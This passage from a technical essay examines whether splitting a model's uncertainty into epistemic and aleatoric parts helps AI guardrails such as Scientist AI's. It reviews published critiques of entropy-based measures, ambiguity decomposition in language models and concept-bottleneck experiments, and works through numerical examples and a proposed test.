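Developers could decide in advance which statements count as theories, for instance only general claims about causes. The division between doubt about theories and chance would then be stable, but it might not be useful. The claim that a river flooded last night is not general, so doubt about it would count as chance, even though anyone could settle it by looking at the river.

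### Objections to the entropy measures

Even with a fixed list of theories, some researchers find the behavior of the two measures unacceptable. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, list properties that such measures should have and show that the entropy split violates several of them. One is that epistemic uncertainty should be greatest for a learner who considers every probability between 0 and 1 equally plausible, which is a common way to represent complete ignorance. Mutual information gives this learner only 0.28 bits. It gives the maximum of 1 bit for the coin with two heads or two tails, even though the learner in that case has ruled out every probability except 0 and 1.

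Total uncertainty is 1 bit in both cases, because the entropy of the averaged prediction depends only on the average. Wimmer and colleagues think total uncertainty should rise when the theories' predictions spread further apart around the same average. They also want epistemic uncertainty to stay the same if every theory's prediction moves by the same amount. With two equally weighted theories, however, predictions of 0.4 and 0.6 give 0.03 bits of epistemic uncertainty, and lowering both by 0.4, to 0 and 0.2, raises it to 0.11 bits.

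These results are less damaging if we want to know how much identifying the right theory would help us predict the outcome. It would tell us the outcome for the coin with two identical sides, but still leave a lot to chance for a coin of unknown bias. The difference between no risk and a 20% risk may well also matter more for a guardrail than the difference between 40% and 60%. Mutual information is a poor measure of ignorance in general, but a guardrail doesn't need such a general measure.

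A harder objection is Wimmer and colleagues' conclusion that the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty cannot be separated from the learner's doubt about theories. In the example of A and B, the true value is 0.47 bits if A is right and 0.88 if B is right, so the average of 0.74 is wrong either way. The true value could also lie outside this range, since it is 0.29 bits if the missing third theory from the earlier example is right and the event has a probability of 0.05.

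### Two words for too many quantities

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that researchers use the two terms to mean several things. "Aleatoric" may refer to the randomness of the training data, the randomness of the test data, the average entropy under the theories, or the entropy that would remain after unlimited data. "Epistemic" may refer to doubt about a model's parameters or to the amount by which new data would reduce doubt about a prediction.

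These quantities can differ a lot. For theories A and B, the entropy of the weights is 0.92 bits, but only 0.26 bits of this bear on the event. For the two theories about kilograms and pounds, doubt about which is right doesn't affect predictions of what people will observe. Some researchers use variance in place of entropy. The total variance for A and B is 0.25, of which 0.08 comes from disagreement between them, so the epistemic share is 32% rather than the 26% given by entropy.

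Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest treating mutual information as an estimate of how much the entropy of a prediction would fall after unlimited new data. In our example, the estimate is 0.26 bits, but the entropy would fall by 0.53 bits if A is right and by 0.12 bits if B is right. They compared the estimate with the actual reduction after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations, using very simple models that allow exact calculation and are guaranteed to converge on the true process. The estimate could be far off when there were few observations, which is when a user most needs to know whether to collect more data, and it improved as observations accumulated.

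It also matters which data someone collects, since a trial could remove the doubt in the earlier drug example but more hospital records could not. Bickford Smith and colleagues include this choice in their definition. If $\pi$ is the plan for collecting data and $h$ measures the uncertainty of a prediction, the reducible part is

$$h(\text{now}) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[h(\text{after the new data})\right]$$

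A doubt can then be reducible under one plan and irreducible under another.

Despite these criticisms, mutual information works quite well for choosing data. Bickford Smith and colleagues report experiments in which choosing the examples with the highest mutual information improved a model more than choosing those with the highest total entropy, even though total entropy was generally the better estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty. They suggest that mutual information better tracks what a model will learn from the next observation, which matters more when only a few examples can be chosen. This is the best evidence here for the 2025 plan to have Scientist AI suggest experiments, but it has little bearing on guardrails.

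### Measuring doubt by what it costs

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting instead from a decision and the losses that its possible outcomes would bring. They define uncertainty as the loss a decision maker expects from the best available action. This definition gives entropy when the task is to state a probability and the penalty is log loss, and variance when the task is to make a single guess and the penalty is squared error. A guardrail has a different task, and its losses are very uneven.

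Suppose the loss is 1 unit for blocking a safe action and 1,000 units for allowing a harmful one. In the first case, the two theories are A and B, and the event they predict is harm. In the second, a theory with a weight of 1% predicts that harm is certain, and the others predict no harm.

| | A and B | One theory with a weight of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Epistemic uncertainty in bits | 0.26 | 0.08 |
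| Expected loss now | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Expected loss after identifying the right theory | 0.50 | 0 |

In both cases, the guardrail should block the action for now. In the first case, finding out whether A or B is right would make no difference, because even B's risk of 0.3 is far too high. The second case has less than a third as much epistemic uncertainty in bits, but resolving it would almost certainly allow the action. A guardrail that requested tests wherever epistemic entropy was highest would wrongly investigate the first case.

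### Language models and opposite labels

Separating doubt from chance is harder with a language model because the user's question may also be ambiguous. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies the traditional definitions. If someone asks a language model for the probability that a fair coin lands heads, no extra training or context can improve on 50%. If the model lacks knowledge, more informative training data or examples in the prompt may help.

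Other researchers count an unclear question as a source of aleatoric uncertainty, because a model cannot learn from better training which meaning the user had in mind. In input clarification ensembling, a language model generates several clearer versions of a question, answers each, and combines the answers. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes this method and proposes instead inferring the source of the uncertainty from repeated answers to the original question.

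*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the formula for clarified questions is the same as for theories, but with the labels swapped. Disagreement between versions of the question counts as aleatoric, and the average entropy within each version counts as epistemic. In the earlier tap water example, the probability that the water is unsafe is 0.3 if "unsafe" means over a legal limit and 0.05 if it means likely to make someone ill. With equal weights, the average probability is 0.175, which has an entropy of 0.67 bits. Disagreement between the versions accounts for 0.09 bits, and the average entropy within them accounts for 0.58. This method labels the 0.58 bits epistemic even if the model has all the information about the water and the remaining uncertainty is chance.

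This matters for Scientist AI because the Explainer can propose both theories and interpretations of a question. If the system puts them on one list, a high epistemic number could mean either that someone should run an experiment or that someone should ask the user a question. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) avoids some of this confusion by dividing uncertainty into ambiguity in the input, gaps in knowledge, and randomness in how the model picks its words. The third category would not apply to a Predictor, which returns a probability without choosing any words. The paper also cites an earlier argument that in open-ended conversations the classical definitions "contradict each other and lose their meaning".

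*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) tests whether epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty behave differently in networks that predict concepts people can understand and base their final answer on them. Epistemic uncertainty is measured as disagreement within an ensemble, and the network learns aleatoric uncertainty separately as a measure of ambiguity. Epistemic uncertainty was related to the network's mistakes, while aleatoric uncertainty was nearly the same for right and wrong predictions. Aleatoric uncertainty was related to disagreement between human annotators, but only when the training data included labels for it.

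The researchers then replaced some of the predicted concepts with the correct ones, choosing those with the highest epistemic uncertainty, those with the highest aleatoric uncertainty, or a random selection. The two measures selected different concepts, and correcting them affected the results differently. This pattern held across repeated runs, which varied by 0.2 percentage points for the aleatoric choice and 2.4 points for the epistemic one. This test is more useful than a correlation because the researchers acted on the split and observed what changed. But a network that needs labels of human disagreement to recognize ambiguity would be of limited help with questions nobody has labelled, including most questions about new technologies.

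### What the split cannot show

Both parts of the split describe the system's beliefs, which may be wrong. In the earlier example of a machine with a fault on 30% of days, the system gave almost all the weight to a false theory that put the rate at 20%, so its epistemic uncertainty is practically zero. If its prediction were right, its log loss would average 0.72 bits, the entropy of that prediction, but the actual average is 0.92 bits. Wimmer and colleagues note that analyses of epistemic uncertainty often leave out this kind of error because it is hard to treat formally.

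*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) addresses the problem by adding a bias term that compares the model with an external standard. This makes the accounting more complete, but someone has to supply the standard. A few hundred more days of records would be enough for a machine, though there may be nothing to compare the prediction with when it concerns a disaster that has never happened.

Supporters of Scientist AI have a good answer to many of these objections, because the design's basic safety rule does not require separating doubt from chance. The guardrail compares the averaged probability of harm with a threshold, and this average stays the same wherever one draws the line between the two. The system can also show the theories. "One theory with a weight of 1% predicts certain harm, and the others predict none" is more useful to an operator than "0.08 bits of epistemic uncertainty".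 The first statement gives people a reason to test that theory, and it does not require anyone to decide what is truly random.

However, the system can show the minority theory only if the Explainer finds it.

### A test with three kinds of doubt

To show that the split improves decisions, a study would have to include an alternative to blocking every doubtful action. Suppose a guardrail receives three requests, each with a 1% probability of harm, and the losses are the same as before. For the first, every theory gives a probability of 1%. For the second, a theory with a weight of 1% predicts certain harm. For the third, the answer follows from known facts, but the network hasn't done the calculation. An experiment adds 0.1 units of loss and settles the second case, while a long calculation adds 0.01 and settles the third.

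| Policy | Expected loss over the three requests |
|---|---|
| Block all three | 2.97 |
| Try both the calculation and the experiment every time | 1.32 |
| Identify the kind of doubt correctly and respond to it | 1.10 |

Most of the improvement comes from investigating at all, which doesn't require separating doubt about theories from chance. Correct diagnosis saves a further 0.22 units by avoiding useless tests, and would save much more if experiments were expensive or slow, as clinical trials are. If the system mistook the second case for chance, it would block the action without a test and lose 0.89 units more than necessary.

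Researchers could run this comparison in an artificial world where they know the true theory and can calculate the exact answers. Every policy should have the same Predictor and the same budget for tests and computation. One policy should receive only the averaged probability, another the split between doubt about theories and chance, measured in bits, and a third the separate predictions of the leading theories. In some cases, the Explainer's proposals should omit the true theory.

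The researchers should also check whether the split is accurate. If the system reports 0.26 bits of epistemic uncertainty for a large group of questions, identifying the right theory should reduce its average log loss on them by about 0.26 bits. If the loss falls by much less, the system has mistaken chance for doubt about theories. The split is worth having if the policy that uses it also loses less than the one that investigates every case, but developers can leave the bits out if using the separate predictions works just as well.
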